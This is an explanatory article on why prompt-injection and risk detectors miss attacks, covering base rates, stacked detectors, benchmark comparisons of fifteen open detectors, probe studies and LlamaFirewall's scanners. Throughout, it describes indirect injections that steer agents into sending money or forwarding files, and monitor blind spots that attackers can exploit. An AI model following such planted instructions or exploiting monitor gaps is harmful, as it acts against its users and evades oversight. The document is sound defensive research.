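# Missed detections in prompt-injection and risk classifiers, and the controls behind them

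## What a missed detection is, and how misses combine across controls

A missed detection, also called a false negative or a miss, is a harmful item that a detector fails to flag. Companies that deploy large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often run a detector as a separate program alongside the main model. It looks for harmful text, such as instructions an attacker has planted in a document or a request for help with a weapon. The detector is usually a classifier, which scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Some classifiers are small models trained only for this task, and others are full language models that work from a written description of what to look for. All of them miss some attacks. How much harm follows depends on how often they miss and on what other safeguards could stop the attack.

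### Agents, injections and the places for a detector

An agent is a language model that calls tools, such as email, a shell (a program that runs commands on a computer) or a payment service, to carry out a user's task. The model proposes a tool call, and the surrounding software executes it and adds the resulting text, called the tool output, to the input the model uses to choose its next step. For example, an agent asked to pay this month's invoices might search the user's mailbox, read the messages it finds and send the money. Outsiders wrote those messages and can use them to influence what the agent does.

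Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the model's input. In the indirect form, the text arrives in content that the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page, so the user is the victim and may never see the text. Both forms work because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates them. For example, if an invoice contains a sentence that directs the payment elsewhere, the model may follow it as an instruction.

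A detector can run at any of four points along this path. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, a platform for building AI applications, lists them as user input, tool call, tool response and output. A detector on the user input can catch direct injections and forbidden requests. One on the tool response (the tool output) can catch an indirect injection before the main model reads it. A detector on the tool call examines the action the agent proposes, and one on the output examines the final answer, after any payment has gone through.

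A detector's position in a system determines what evidence it has. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tests a monitor called AlignmentCheck, which judges whether an agent's latest tool call serves a goal that the user did not set. The monitor receives the user's request and the agent's tool calls, but no tool outputs. It therefore never reads the injected text and can catch an injection only through the tool calls the agent makes next.

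### Two error rates and one threshold

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the detector does not flag. It equals one minus the catch rate, which statisticians call recall. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the detector flags. The two rates have different denominators. A false-positive rate of 1% means that the detector flags 1% of the harmless items, but these can still be most of the items it flags.

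The detector flags every item that scores at or above a threshold and lets the rest through. In practice, no threshold separates attacks from harmless text perfectly, because their scores overlap. A security newsletter may discuss prompt injection at length, for example, while an attack may read like routine correspondence. If an operator lowers the threshold, the detector flags more attacks and more harmless text, so the miss rate falls and the false-positive rate rises. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

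*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the two extremes. A detector that flags everything has a catch rate and a false-positive rate of 100%, and one that flags nothing has 0% for both. Changing any real detector's threshold moves it along a curve between those points, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To reduce misses and false positives at once, the operator needs a detector with a better curve.

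Someone also has to choose the threshold in advance, using existing data. Abbasi and colleagues, for example, set theirs so that 80% of the attacks in their training data scored at or above it. This fixes the miss rate at 20% for those attacks but doesn't guarantee any particular rate for attacks that look different.

### Unscreened, out of scope, or below the threshold

A harmful item can get past a detector in three ways, and they call for different repairs.

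An unscreened item never reaches the detector, as in an example from Microsoft's documentation. A developer sets up filters for violent content on a model, then gives an agent built on that model its own filters, which cover the user's input and the final answer but not tool calls or tool responses. The agent's filters fully override the model's, so no filter scans violent content in a tool response, however good the classifier is.

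An out-of-scope risk is a harm that the detector's makers did not build or train it to recognise. A detector of planted instructions is not designed to flag a fraudulent invoice that contains a wrong account number but no instruction. Older research on intrusion detection describes a similar gap in signature-based systems, which compare activity with a list of known attacks. Axelsson notes that when the US defence research agency DARPA had such systems tested on attacks new to them, their detection rates fell sharply. Configuration can produce the same gap. In Foundry, a developer can assign an agent a groundedness check, which tests whether source material supports an answer, but the platform does not yet support that check for agents, so it has no effect.

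The remaining kind, the below-threshold miss, is a harmful item that the detector screened and that belonged to a class it should recognise, but that scored too low. Lowering the threshold can fix only this kind of miss, and an operator can easily move it the wrong way. In Foundry's settings for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, Low flags content of low severity and above, while High flags only the most severe content. Yet the documentation labels Low "least restrictive" and High "most restrictive", so an operator who relied on the labels and picked High for safety would let more content through.

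The distinction affects how one should read a published miss rate. Suppose a deployment receives 100 harmful items (the numbers here are invented). Ten travel by a route that the detector does not cover. Another 15 belong to a class that it was never meant to recognise, and it flags none of them. It flags 80% of the other 75, or 60 items. A test that uses only in-scope items would correctly report a 20% miss rate for those items. The deployment's miss rate is 40%, and the threshold accounts for 15 of the 40 misses.

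### When attacks are rare

Most of what an agent reads is harmless, and this changes what a flag means. Suppose an agent reads 10,000 tool outputs, of which 10 contain an injection, and suppose its detector has a catch rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. These are again invented round numbers. The detector flags 8 of the 10 injected outputs and misses 2. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 harmless outputs, or about 100. Of some 108 flags, 8 are real. The share of flags that are real is the detector's precision, here about 7%, and it follows from a short formula in which π stands for the share of items that are attacks:

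precision = (π × catch rate) ÷ (π × catch rate + (1 − π) × false-positive rate)

When π is one in a thousand, harmless items so outnumber harmful ones that a classifier with an 80% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate produces mostly false alarms. People who hear those two rates tend to expect most alarms to be genuine, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson applied the point to intrusion detection. He imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so two records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At a rate of one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be genuine. Citing studies of plant operators, he argued that people stop paying attention to alarms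 well before so few are genuine. He concluded that such a system is limited more by how well it suppresses false alarms than by how well it recognises attacks.

The same arithmetic applies to current detectors for agents. Abbasi and colleagues trained one that ranked a random hijacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time. When they assumed that 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alerts for each true one. This problem would not have shown up in the eleven published evaluations they audited, because attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. For the same reason, *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), a re-evaluation of prompt-injection detectors, treats the catch rate at a 1% false-positive rate as the figure that matters.

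When attacks are rare, there is therefore pressure to choose a threshold that misses more of them. The table shows one detector applied to the same 10,000 outputs at three invented settings.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 0.1% | 5 | about 10 | 5 |
| Middle | 80% | 1% | 8 | about 100 | 2 |
| Low | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | about 1,000 | 0.5 |

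Reviewers are unlikely to read a thousand false flags to find nine or ten attacks. If the detector blocks automatically, nobody has to read the flags, but the false ones can break users' tasks. At the middle setting, an agent that reads 20 tool outputs during a task has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, if errors are independent (1 − 0.99²⁰). An operator whose customers complain about broken tasks will be tempted to switch to the setting in the top row, which misses half of the attacks.

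The unflagged outputs look reassuring by comparison, since all but 2 of the roughly 9,892 that pass at the middle setting are harmless. Axelsson found the same in his own calculation and saw no cause for concern, which is fair for a system that alerts a guard. It is less reassuring for an agent with access to a bank account, because the proportion of misses among unflagged outputs doesn't measure how much harm one miss can do.

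### Two detectors

An obvious response to misses is to add a second detector. The effect depends on how the operator combines the two detectors and whether they miss the same cases. Let m1 and m2 be their miss rates.

Suppose first that either detector can block. An attack then succeeds in passing only if both miss it:

joint miss rate = m1 × (chance that the second misses an attack that the first has missed)

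If two detectors with miss rates m1 and m2 make statistically independent errors, their joint miss rate is m1·m2. With 20% each, that is 4%. But the errors may not be independent. If the second detector misses everything the first misses, the joint rate stays at 20%. In general, the highest possible joint rate is the smaller of m1 and m2.

To reduce false flags, an operator may instead require both detectors to flag an input before it is blocked. A miss by either one then lets the attack through. If the detectors miss attacks independently, at rates m1 and m2, the combined miss rate is 1 − (1 − m1)(1 − m2), or 36% for two detectors that each miss 20%. Overlap between their misses lowers the combined rate, to 20% if both miss exactly the same attacks, but it can never fall below the larger of the two individual rates.

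False positives change in the opposite direction from misses. In the table, each detector has a miss rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and the sample is again the 10,000 outputs with 10 injections.

| Arrangement | Joint miss rate | Joint false-positive rate | Misses | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 20% | 1% | 2 | about 100 |
| Either can block, independent errors | 4% | 1.99% | 0.4 | about 199 |
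| Either can block, identical misses | 20% | 1% to 2% | 2 | about 100 to 200 |
| Both must agree, independent errors | 36% | 0.01% | 3.6 | about 1 |

The third row is the most worrying case, because the operator has added a second detector and perhaps doubled the false flags without stopping any additional attacks.

### Why hard cases tend to defeat both

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Separate teams would write the same program, and the versions would run side by side so that one could take over when another failed. Two versions that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together once in a million, if their failures were independent. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption of independence in the 1980s with 27 versions of a program and a million test cases. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood,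 Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts that the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Even so, systems that took a majority vote among three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions.

The explanation turns on difficulty. Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 that each input has its own probability of defeating a randomly chosen program, and Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that teams build by deliberately different methods. Carried over to detectors, the reasoning goes as follows. Write θ1(x) for the chance that the first detector misses a particular attack x, and θ2(x) for the second. For any one attack the two may well err independently, so that the chance of a double miss is θ1(x)·θ2(x). Nobody knows which attack will come next,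 however, and the average over all attacks is

joint miss rate = m1·m2 + covariance of θ1 and θ2

The covariance is positive when attacks that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other. If each attack is as hard for one detector as for the other, the covariance equals the variance in difficulty across attacks, which is zero only when every attack is equally hard.

Suppose 80% of attacks are easy and each detector misses 5% of them, while the other 20% are hard and each detector misses 80% of them. Each detector alone misses 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20% of attacks, as before. The chance that both miss an attack is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.8², or 13%, more than three times the 4% that independence predicts. The second detector misses 65% of the attacks that the first one missed, compared with 20% of all attacks, because four fifths of the attacks the first one missed are hard.

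The joint miss rate is lower if different attacks are hard for each detector. If 20% of attacks are still hard for each, but the two groups do not overlap, the remaining 60% are easy for both. Each detector still misses 20% of attacks overall, but both miss the same attack only 1.75% of the time, below the 4% expected if their misses were independent. Littlewood and Miller showed that such a result is possible in theory. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming it in a real application, and advised measuring the dependence.

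Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, applied the model to pairs of intrusion detectors, and two of their conclusions apply directly here. The first is that the two best detectors may not make the best pair, because a weaker one may add more if it catches what the other misses. The second is that testers should report miss rates by type of attack. An operator can then take the smaller of the two miss rates for each type, weight it by how common that type is, and add up the results. The total is a ceiling on the joint miss rate, whether or not the detectors' misses are independent. For the non-overlapping detectors above, this ceiling is 5%, while the overall miss rates alone give a ceiling no lower than 20%.

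Littlewood and Strigini argue that probabilistic models of accidental failure also apply to deliberate attacks, because the defender is still uncertain about what will arrive next, and probability is the way to reason about that uncertainty. This seems right as far as it goes, but they also point out that attackers control the mix of attacks and may exploit a hole intensively once they have found it. In the worked case, an attacker who learns to send only hard attacks faces a joint miss rate of 64%, although neither detector has changed.

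### Controls that need a flag, and the expected harm

Anything the detectors miss goes on to the next control that runs on it, if there is one. A flag-dependent control runs only when an earlier detector has flagged something. Examples are human review of flagged sessions and a slower, more careful classifier that re-examines what a fast one has flagged. Such controls can clear false flags and limit the damage from attacks the detector caught, but they cannot catch the attacks it missed, because they run only on what it flagged. The fast and slow classifiers together form the "both must agree" arrangement, which can have fewer false positives than the fast classifier alone, but its miss rate cannot be lower.

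An always-on control applies whether or not anything was flagged, so a miss upstream does not disable it. Examples include a network block that stops an agent from contacting unknown servers, a spending limit, and a rule that the user must confirm every payment. A rule that the user must confirm only suspicious payments does not qualify, because it depends on a payment being flagged. A second detector counts as always-on if it screens every item itself. Always-on controls can still fail, for example if the user confirms a fraudulent payment without reading it.

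These pieces fit into one estimate:

expected harm = attacks × miss rate × chance that later controls fail, given a miss × loss

In an invented example, a system faces 1,000 attacks a year, its detector misses 20% of them, the later controls fail after 10% of those misses, and each attack that gets through causes a $5,000 loss. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. If every later control is flag-dependent, they fail after every miss, and the expected harm rises to $1 million. Halving the detector's miss rate would cut the expected harm from the original $100,000 to $50,000. A spending limit that caps each loss at $500 would cut it from $100,000 to $10,000 without any change to the detector.

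In the formula, "given a miss" means that the later control's failure rate is calculated only over attacks that the detector missed. If the same features make an attack hard for both controls, the later control may fail against 10% of attacks in general but 30% of those the detector missed. The estimate should use 30%, which makes the result three times as high as 10% would.

Using averages can cause a similarly large error when losses vary. If 900 of the 1,000 attacks would cost $1,000 each and the other 100 would cost $41,000 each, the average loss is still $5,000. If the detector misses 15% of the cheaper attacks and 65% of the expensive ones, the overall miss rate is still 20%. With later controls that fail 10% of the time against either group, the expected harm is $280,000, rather than the $100,000 calculated from the averages, because the detector misses a larger share of the expensive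 attacks. The estimate is therefore safer when the operator calculates the expected harm for each type of attack and then adds up the results.

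## Fifteen prompt-injection detectors tested on agent tool outputs

Teams that want to screen their agents' tool outputs can download a detector for free, and usually choose one by its published scores. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* (Mozilla.ai, 2025) compared ten open detectors on BIPIA, a collection of emails, tables and other documents with planted instructions. Only PIGuard did well on both emails and tables, catching 96% of the injections in emails and 94% of those in tables. The post called it a strong guardrail against indirect injection. But the harmless examples were prompts from a different dataset, so the comparison did not measure how often PIGuard flags harmless emails.

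In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, published in October 2026, Zhuowen Liu of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology tested fifteen detectors to see whether such scores predict how a detector performs inside an agent. PIGuard again came first on BIPIA, but it caught almost no injections in a simulated agent's tool outputs when the threshold was set to keep false positives rare.

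### Replaying the correct tool calls

Testing a detector requires tool outputs known to be harmless and others known to contain an injection. Liu built both from two existing benchmarks for agents. AgentDojo simulates a bank, an office workspace, the messaging service Slack and a travel site, while τ-bench simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Each benchmark includes the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. Liu ran those calls with a script, without a language model, in an environment with no planted injections, so every output was harmless. This produced 339 outputs from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 outputs from 675 τ-bench tasks.

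To obtain injected outputs, Liu placed one of AgentDojo's ready-made attacks at every point where the benchmark allows one and repeated the calls from the clean run. An output counted as injected if it differed from the clean output of the same call, since only the planted text could explain a difference. An earlier attempt to find injected outputs by searching for the attack's wording failed because AgentDojo converts results to YAML, a text format that breaks long lines in new places. That search labelled every output containing an attack template as harmless, so correct flags would have been counted as false positives.

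τ-bench has no slots for attacks, so Liu added them to the names of products in the retailer's catalogue, which a seller on a marketplace would write. The attacks themselves came from a third benchmark, InjecAgent. The result was 584 injected outputs. Liu also tested the detectors on BIPIA, this time with harmless emails, tables and code from BIPIA itself.

Since attacks are rare in practice, Liu compared catch rates at the threshold where each detector flags 1% of harmless items. At its default threshold, PIGuard catches 73.1% of AgentDojo injections but also flags 20% of the harmless outputs in the same test. At a 1% false-positive rate, it catches only 2.1% of the injections, because some harmless outputs score higher than nearly all of them. For example, PIGuard gives a score of 1.00 to a short confirmation that a password has been updated.

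Liu set each detector's threshold on the same harmless outputs used to measure it. This favours the detectors, because an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. The 585 harmless AgentDojo outputs come from three replays of the same calls, one for each attack template, so they contain at most 195 distinct texts, and a 1% threshold depends on about two of them. For one language model that Liu tested as a judge, the 95% interval for the catch rate ran from 27% to 75%, because a few harmless outputs had high scores.

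### Catch rates and blocked tasks

The table shows seven of the fifteen detectors. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its harmless outputs. Catch rates use the 1% threshold and blocked tasks use the default threshold, so each row combines results from two configurations.

| Detector | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught | Harmless AgentDojo tasks blocked | Harmless τ-bench tasks blocked |
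|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | 59.8% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | 17.5% | 67.7% |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | 28.9% | 6.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M), from Meta | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | 0.0% | 1.6% |

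Horizon-Labs has the highest catch rate on both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and blocks almost no harmless tasks, but it still misses nearly a fifth of the injections in AgentDojo and more than three fifths of those in BIPIA. Prismor and Sheltron almost swap places between the two agent benchmarks, so a team choosing between them on AgentDojo alone would pick the one that misses about 85% of the τ-bench injections.

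Liu used Kendall's rank correlation to measure how similarly two benchmarks rank the same detectors. It is 1 if the benchmarks put every pair of detectors in the same order, 0 if they agree on half of the pairs and −1 if they disagree on all of them. When detectors are ranked by catch rate, the correlation is 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench, and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. A correlation of 0.28 means that the benchmarks agree on about 64% of pairs. With only fifteen detectors, a correlation below roughly 0.4 can't be distinguished from chance, so a weak relation between the benchmarks may exist, but it would still be a poor basis for choosing a detector.

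False-positive rates carry over better between the two agent benchmarks. Their rank correlation is 0.67, meaning that about five in six pairs of detectors are in the same order on both. But false-positive rates on ordinary prose don't predict those on tool outputs. For example, ProtectAI v2 has a false-positive rate of only 1.2% on emails and 0.5% on web pages, but the rate rises to 30.1% on AgentDojo's outputs and 66.9% on those from τ-bench.

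Liu set a new threshold for each test, so the table leaves out misses that occur when a threshold set on one kind of attack is used on another. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set one threshold for each of three detectors, ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Prompt Guard 2, at a 1% false-positive rate on a set of direct prompts, and kept it for other kinds of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%. The detectors gave the attacks they missed an average score of 0.01 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, so lowering the threshold slightly would not catch many of them.

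The figures for particular detectors may change in deployment, because AgentDojo and τ-bench return tidy synthetic records, while real tools return long documents and cluttered web pages. Format alone affects the results. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20% to 6.7% and its catch rate hardly changed, although at a 1% false-positive rate it still caught only 3% of injections. The study covers no commercial detectors, which companies offer only through closed services. Its single author chose where to plant the τ-bench attacks and used an AI assistant to write and run the code, which is public for others to check. The attacks were all fixed texts from public benchmarks, and an attacker who adapted to a particular detector would lower its catch rate.

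### What the training data explains

Liu could search the training data of two of the fifteen detectors because their makers had published enough about it. One of the two, PIGuard, was trained on data that includes 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. BIPIA divides its attack texts into one half for training and another for testing, and Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from the training half in PIGuard's data but none from the test half. This follows normal practice, and PIGuard's 95.1% catch rate covers only test-half attacks. Yet those attacks come from the same source as the ones in its training data and appear in the same kinds of email and table. PIGuard was also trained on some of the surrounding text, since its data included 31% of BIPIA's harmless emails. When Liu included attacks from both halves, the catch rate rose only to 97.9%.

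PIGuard's training data also includes 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attacks, but as short prompts rather than inside tool outputs. Liu planted all 62 in τ-bench outputs of the same form, which allowed a more controlled comparison of seen and unseen attacks. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs that carried an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those that carried one of the other nine. With only nine unseen attacks, the 3.7-point difference means little, but it shows no sign of a large advantage from having seen the text before.

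Horizon-Labs, by contrast, led both agent benchmarks. Its makers had trained it on the form of input that an agent reads. Liu searched the five public datasets in its training mix that contain injections in documents or tool responses and found no attack text from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent, though the search could find only exact copies. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose form resembles its training inputs, and that having seen the attack strings before matters much less.

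This explains PIGuard's failure on AgentDojo well, and probably Prismor's on τ-bench. Prismor's makers trained it on collections of prompts, and AgentDojo's attacks openly address the model as a direct injection would, whereas the attacks in τ-bench's product names do not. The explanation is less useful for predicting which detectors will succeed. Sheltron's makers also report training on agent inputs, yet it catches only 20.1% of AgentDojo injections. Meta reports no such training in its documentation for Prompt Guard 2, but the 86M version catches more than half of the injections on both agent benchmarks. The detectors also differ in size, age and architecture, so Liu's comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training inputs. That would take an experiment that changes only the training data.

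Detectors can miss attacks when the subject changes, much as they can when the form changes. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a small detector that caught only 43.5% of attacks in prompts about code but nearly all of those in other subject areas.

### Attack goals and judges

All of AgentDojo's attacks are meant to trigger an action, such as sending money or forwarding a file. BIPIA's are more varied. Some change how the model answers the user's own task, for example by making it reply in another encoding. Others, the task-irrelevant attacks, make the model do an unrelated and often harmless chore. At a 1% false-positive rate, every detector except PIGuard misses most of the task-irrelevant attacks. PIGuard, which was trained on BIPIA, catches 93% of them. An older version of Prompt Guard is next with 39%, and none of the others catches more than 20%.

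Whether those misses matter depends on what the operator expects the detector to recognise. Biswas excluded BIPIA's harmless chores, such as recommending a book, because a detector is arguably right to give them a low score, which would make them an out-of-scope risk. But they are still prompt injections, and an operator who wants to stop all planted instructions cannot rely on a detector of dangerous requests. Biswas did test attacks that change the form of the model's answer, and all three detectors missed them with near-zero scores. Sheltron catches 87% of the similar group in Liu's test, so a small detector can recognise attacks of this kind. However, Sheltron catches only 16% of the attacks that plant actively harmful code.

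A detector that reads only a tool output can't take the user's request into account. An instruction to send a payment is normal if the user asked the agent to pay a bill but suspicious if the user asked for a summary. Liu therefore used a general language model as a judge, giving it the user's request and one tool output and asking whether the output contained an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. Liu took the probability of "Yes" as the score, so the same 1% threshold could apply.

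| Judge | AgentDojo injections caught | τ-bench injections caught | BIPIA injections caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

The judges do much better than PIGuard on AgentDojo, and Llama cannot have memorised the benchmark's attacks, because its training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release. But the best dedicated detectors catch more attacks on both agent benchmarks, with about 300 million parameters compared with the judges' 7 or 8 billion. The judges' detection rates also vary with the attack's goal. Qwen catches 61% to 69% of the attacks that involve code but 1% of those that change how the model answers the user's task. This may be because the prompt asked about unrequested actions or tasks, which is a poor description of an attack that makes the model answer the right question in the wrong form.

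Liu did not vary the prompt, so the study cannot show how much of the gap comes from its wording. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B as the judge caught between 11% and 93% of indirect injections, depending on which of four prompts it was given. Much of that range reflects a trade-off between missed injections and false positives. The prompt that caught 93% described the judge as a security analyst, and it also flagged 18.9% of harmless items overall and 91.1% of BIPIA's harmless emails. But better wording can improve both rates. The plainest prompt caught 11% with 1.4% false positives, while one that named indirect injection caught 23.5% with 0.5%.

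Giving the user's request to Sheltron, a small detector, did not help either. Sheltron has an undocumented way to accept the request as a separate input. When Liu used it, the catch rate on AgentDojo at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 20.1% to 9.0%. At the default threshold, the false-positive rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron's makers may never have trained it on inputs of that kind.

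### Tests that a detector can pass without finding the injection

Liu had to use the detectors as their makers released them, but Fomin trained new ones and so controlled exactly what was in their training data. Fomin's detectors were linear probes, simple classifiers that classify text from a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. Fomin collected about 105,000 samples from 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. In the usual test, where the training and test samples come from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. AUC, or area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless sample, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

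Fomin then left out one dataset at a time, trained the probe on the others and tested it on the one left out. The AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Results for individual datasets were also erratic. When InjecAgent was left out, a probe on Llama caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, and a probe on a small Qwen model caught none.

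A likely explanation is that the probes partly learn to recognise datasets. Of the 17 datasets in the main test (Fomin merged two), six contain only attacks and five only harmless text, so for those 11, recognising the dataset is enough to give the right answer. Another classifier identified a sample's dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin does not call this the cause. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and seven standard remedies failed to close the gap.

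Testing on a held-out dataset exposes a misleading cue only if that dataset lacks the cue. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found one that this test does not expose. They studied probes on six open models that ran as agents in AgentDojo. In the usual evaluation, positive examples come from just after the agent has read an injected output, and negative examples come from other moments in the same attacked runs. The two groups therefore also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has just read.

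Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple classifier on seven numbers describing the conversation's position and the lengths of its texts. The classifier had no access to the model or the words. It reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in the applications it had trained on and 0.91 to 0.96 in new ones. The probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so their high scores could not show that they had detected the injections.

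The study compared each attack with three harmless cases from the same moment in the same task. The first, a clean twin, came from a run without the injection. The second, a look-alike, kept the attack's formatting but replaced its request with a harmless notice. The third replaced the injection with an ordinary instruction to a human reader. At the default threshold, the usual probe flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes in familiar applications.

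They then added clean runs, look-alikes and plainly worded attacks to the training data. The table compares the same type of classifier trained with and without these additions, which is close to the experiment missing from Liu's comparison. The figures are medians over the six models at the default threshold.

| What the probe flagged | Familiar applications, usual training data | Familiar applications, with additions | New applications, usual training data | New applications, with additions |
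|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins (harmless) | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Look-alikes (harmless) | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Instructions to people (harmless) | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain wording | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

Removing a misleading cue makes a detector more trustworthy, but doesn't necessarily make it miss fewer attacks. The additions greatly reduced false positives, but in new applications they also made the probe miss 42% of the plainly worded attacks. For attacks that the agent had actually carried out, the effect depended on the threshold. The additions raised the catch rate in new applications from 69% to 82% when the threshold was set to flag 1% of normal outputs in the applications used for training, but lowered it from 82% to 74% when the threshold was set on the new application's own outputs.

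Kale and Vishwanath built on *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026), a study of an agent that works from images as well as text. Li, Fan and Zhuang reported a probe with an AUC of 0.998, but its AUC fell to 0.489, no better than chance, when they compared the injections with scrambled controls.

Training on harmless text that looks like an attack also works best for text of the same kind. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack templates, the improved probe still flagged 49% of them in familiar applications. Shire and Kim found a similar limit with text classifiers. One classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and catch rate) above 0.98 on ordinary test data, but it flagged about a third of the harmless security-related prompts taken from public sources. Adding harmless training examples nearly eliminated false flags on prompts the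 researchers had assembled themselves, but many remained on the public ones.

Liu's method avoids part of this problem by comparing the outputs of the same tool calls with and without an injection, but it includes nothing like the look-alikes. Although Horizon-Labs flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless outputs, that result does not show whether it would flag a mailbox full of colleagues' requests to each other.

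## Stacked scanners for agents: what each added layer stops

An operator can put several scanners around an agent, each reading something different, so that one may catch what another misses. Meta's LlamaFirewall, released as open source in 2025, is one of the few such systems with published results for each layer alone and for two layers together. The 2026 LivePI benchmark paper presents a two-layer defence but reports only its combined result.

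### What LlamaFirewall's scanners read

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes three scanners. The first, Prompt Guard 2, is a small classifier that scans the user's messages and the tool outputs. Its predecessor was meant to detect any attempt to redirect an agent, but it had no access to the user's request and flagged too much harmless text. Meta therefore narrowed version 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques, such as orders to disregard earlier instructions or text that imitates a model's internal formatting. It is not designed to catch a politely worded request to forward a file.

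The second scanner is AlignmentCheck, the monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested. It prompts a large language model to judge each action using the user's request, the earlier tool calls and the agent's reasoning. In one recorded run, the user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. After opening the first site, the agent opened one that the user had never mentioned, and AlignmentCheck flagged that visit.

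AlignmentCheck never reads tool outputs, but the agent may repeat planted text in its reasoning, so Meta suggests running Prompt Guard 2 on AlignmentCheck's input. AlignmentCheck's prompt tells it to accept an action when in doubt, or when the action is related to the request even if not directly aligned with it. This should reduce false flags, but if the user asked the agent to pay a bill, it could also let through a payment to the wrong account.

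The third scanner, CodeShield, checks the code an agent writes for known kinds of security flaw, without running it. An agent can introduce such a flaw without any injection, for example by copying an insecure database query from a popular forum post, and the other two scanners would then have nothing to detect. In a test on 50 hand-labelled samples per programming language, CodeShield missed 21% of the insecure code, and 96% of its flags were correct. The slower and more thorough of its two stages runs only on code the fast stage has flagged, so it cannot catch what the fast stage misses.

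### Two scanners on AgentDojo

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested Prompt Guard 2 and AlignmentCheck on recorded runs from AgentDojo's public leaderboard. Ten language models had each performed the benchmark's tasks once without attacks and once with a single type of injection planted in the tool outputs. The researchers counted a successful attack as stopped if a scanner flagged that run, and a completed task as failed if a scanner flagged the attack-free run.

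| Scanners | Attack success rate | Clean tasks finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.63% | 47.73% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 7.53% | 47.01% |
| AlignmentCheck (Llama 4 Maverick) | 2.89% | 43.09% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.68% |

The two scanners' misses overlap more than they would if they were independent. Among the attacks that succeeded without a scanner, Prompt Guard 2 missed 42.7% (7.53 ÷ 17.63) and AlignmentCheck missed 16.4% (2.89 ÷ 17.63). If their misses were independent, both would miss 7.0% of those attacks, and the attack success rate would be 1.23%. The measured rate is 1.75%, about 40% higher. AlignmentCheck did somewhat worse on the attacks that Prompt Guard 2 missed, failing to catch 23% of them.

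The overlap between the two scanners' misses is still far from complete. If Prompt Guard 2 had missed everything that AlignmentCheck missed, the combined rate would have stayed at 2.89%. The scanners read different evidence, which seems to have helped, although the study did not examine why some attacks got past both. The ten models also worked on the same tasks with the same planted text, so Prompt Guard 2 often scored near-identical tool outputs. The runs are therefore weaker evidence about its misses than the same number of independent runs would be.

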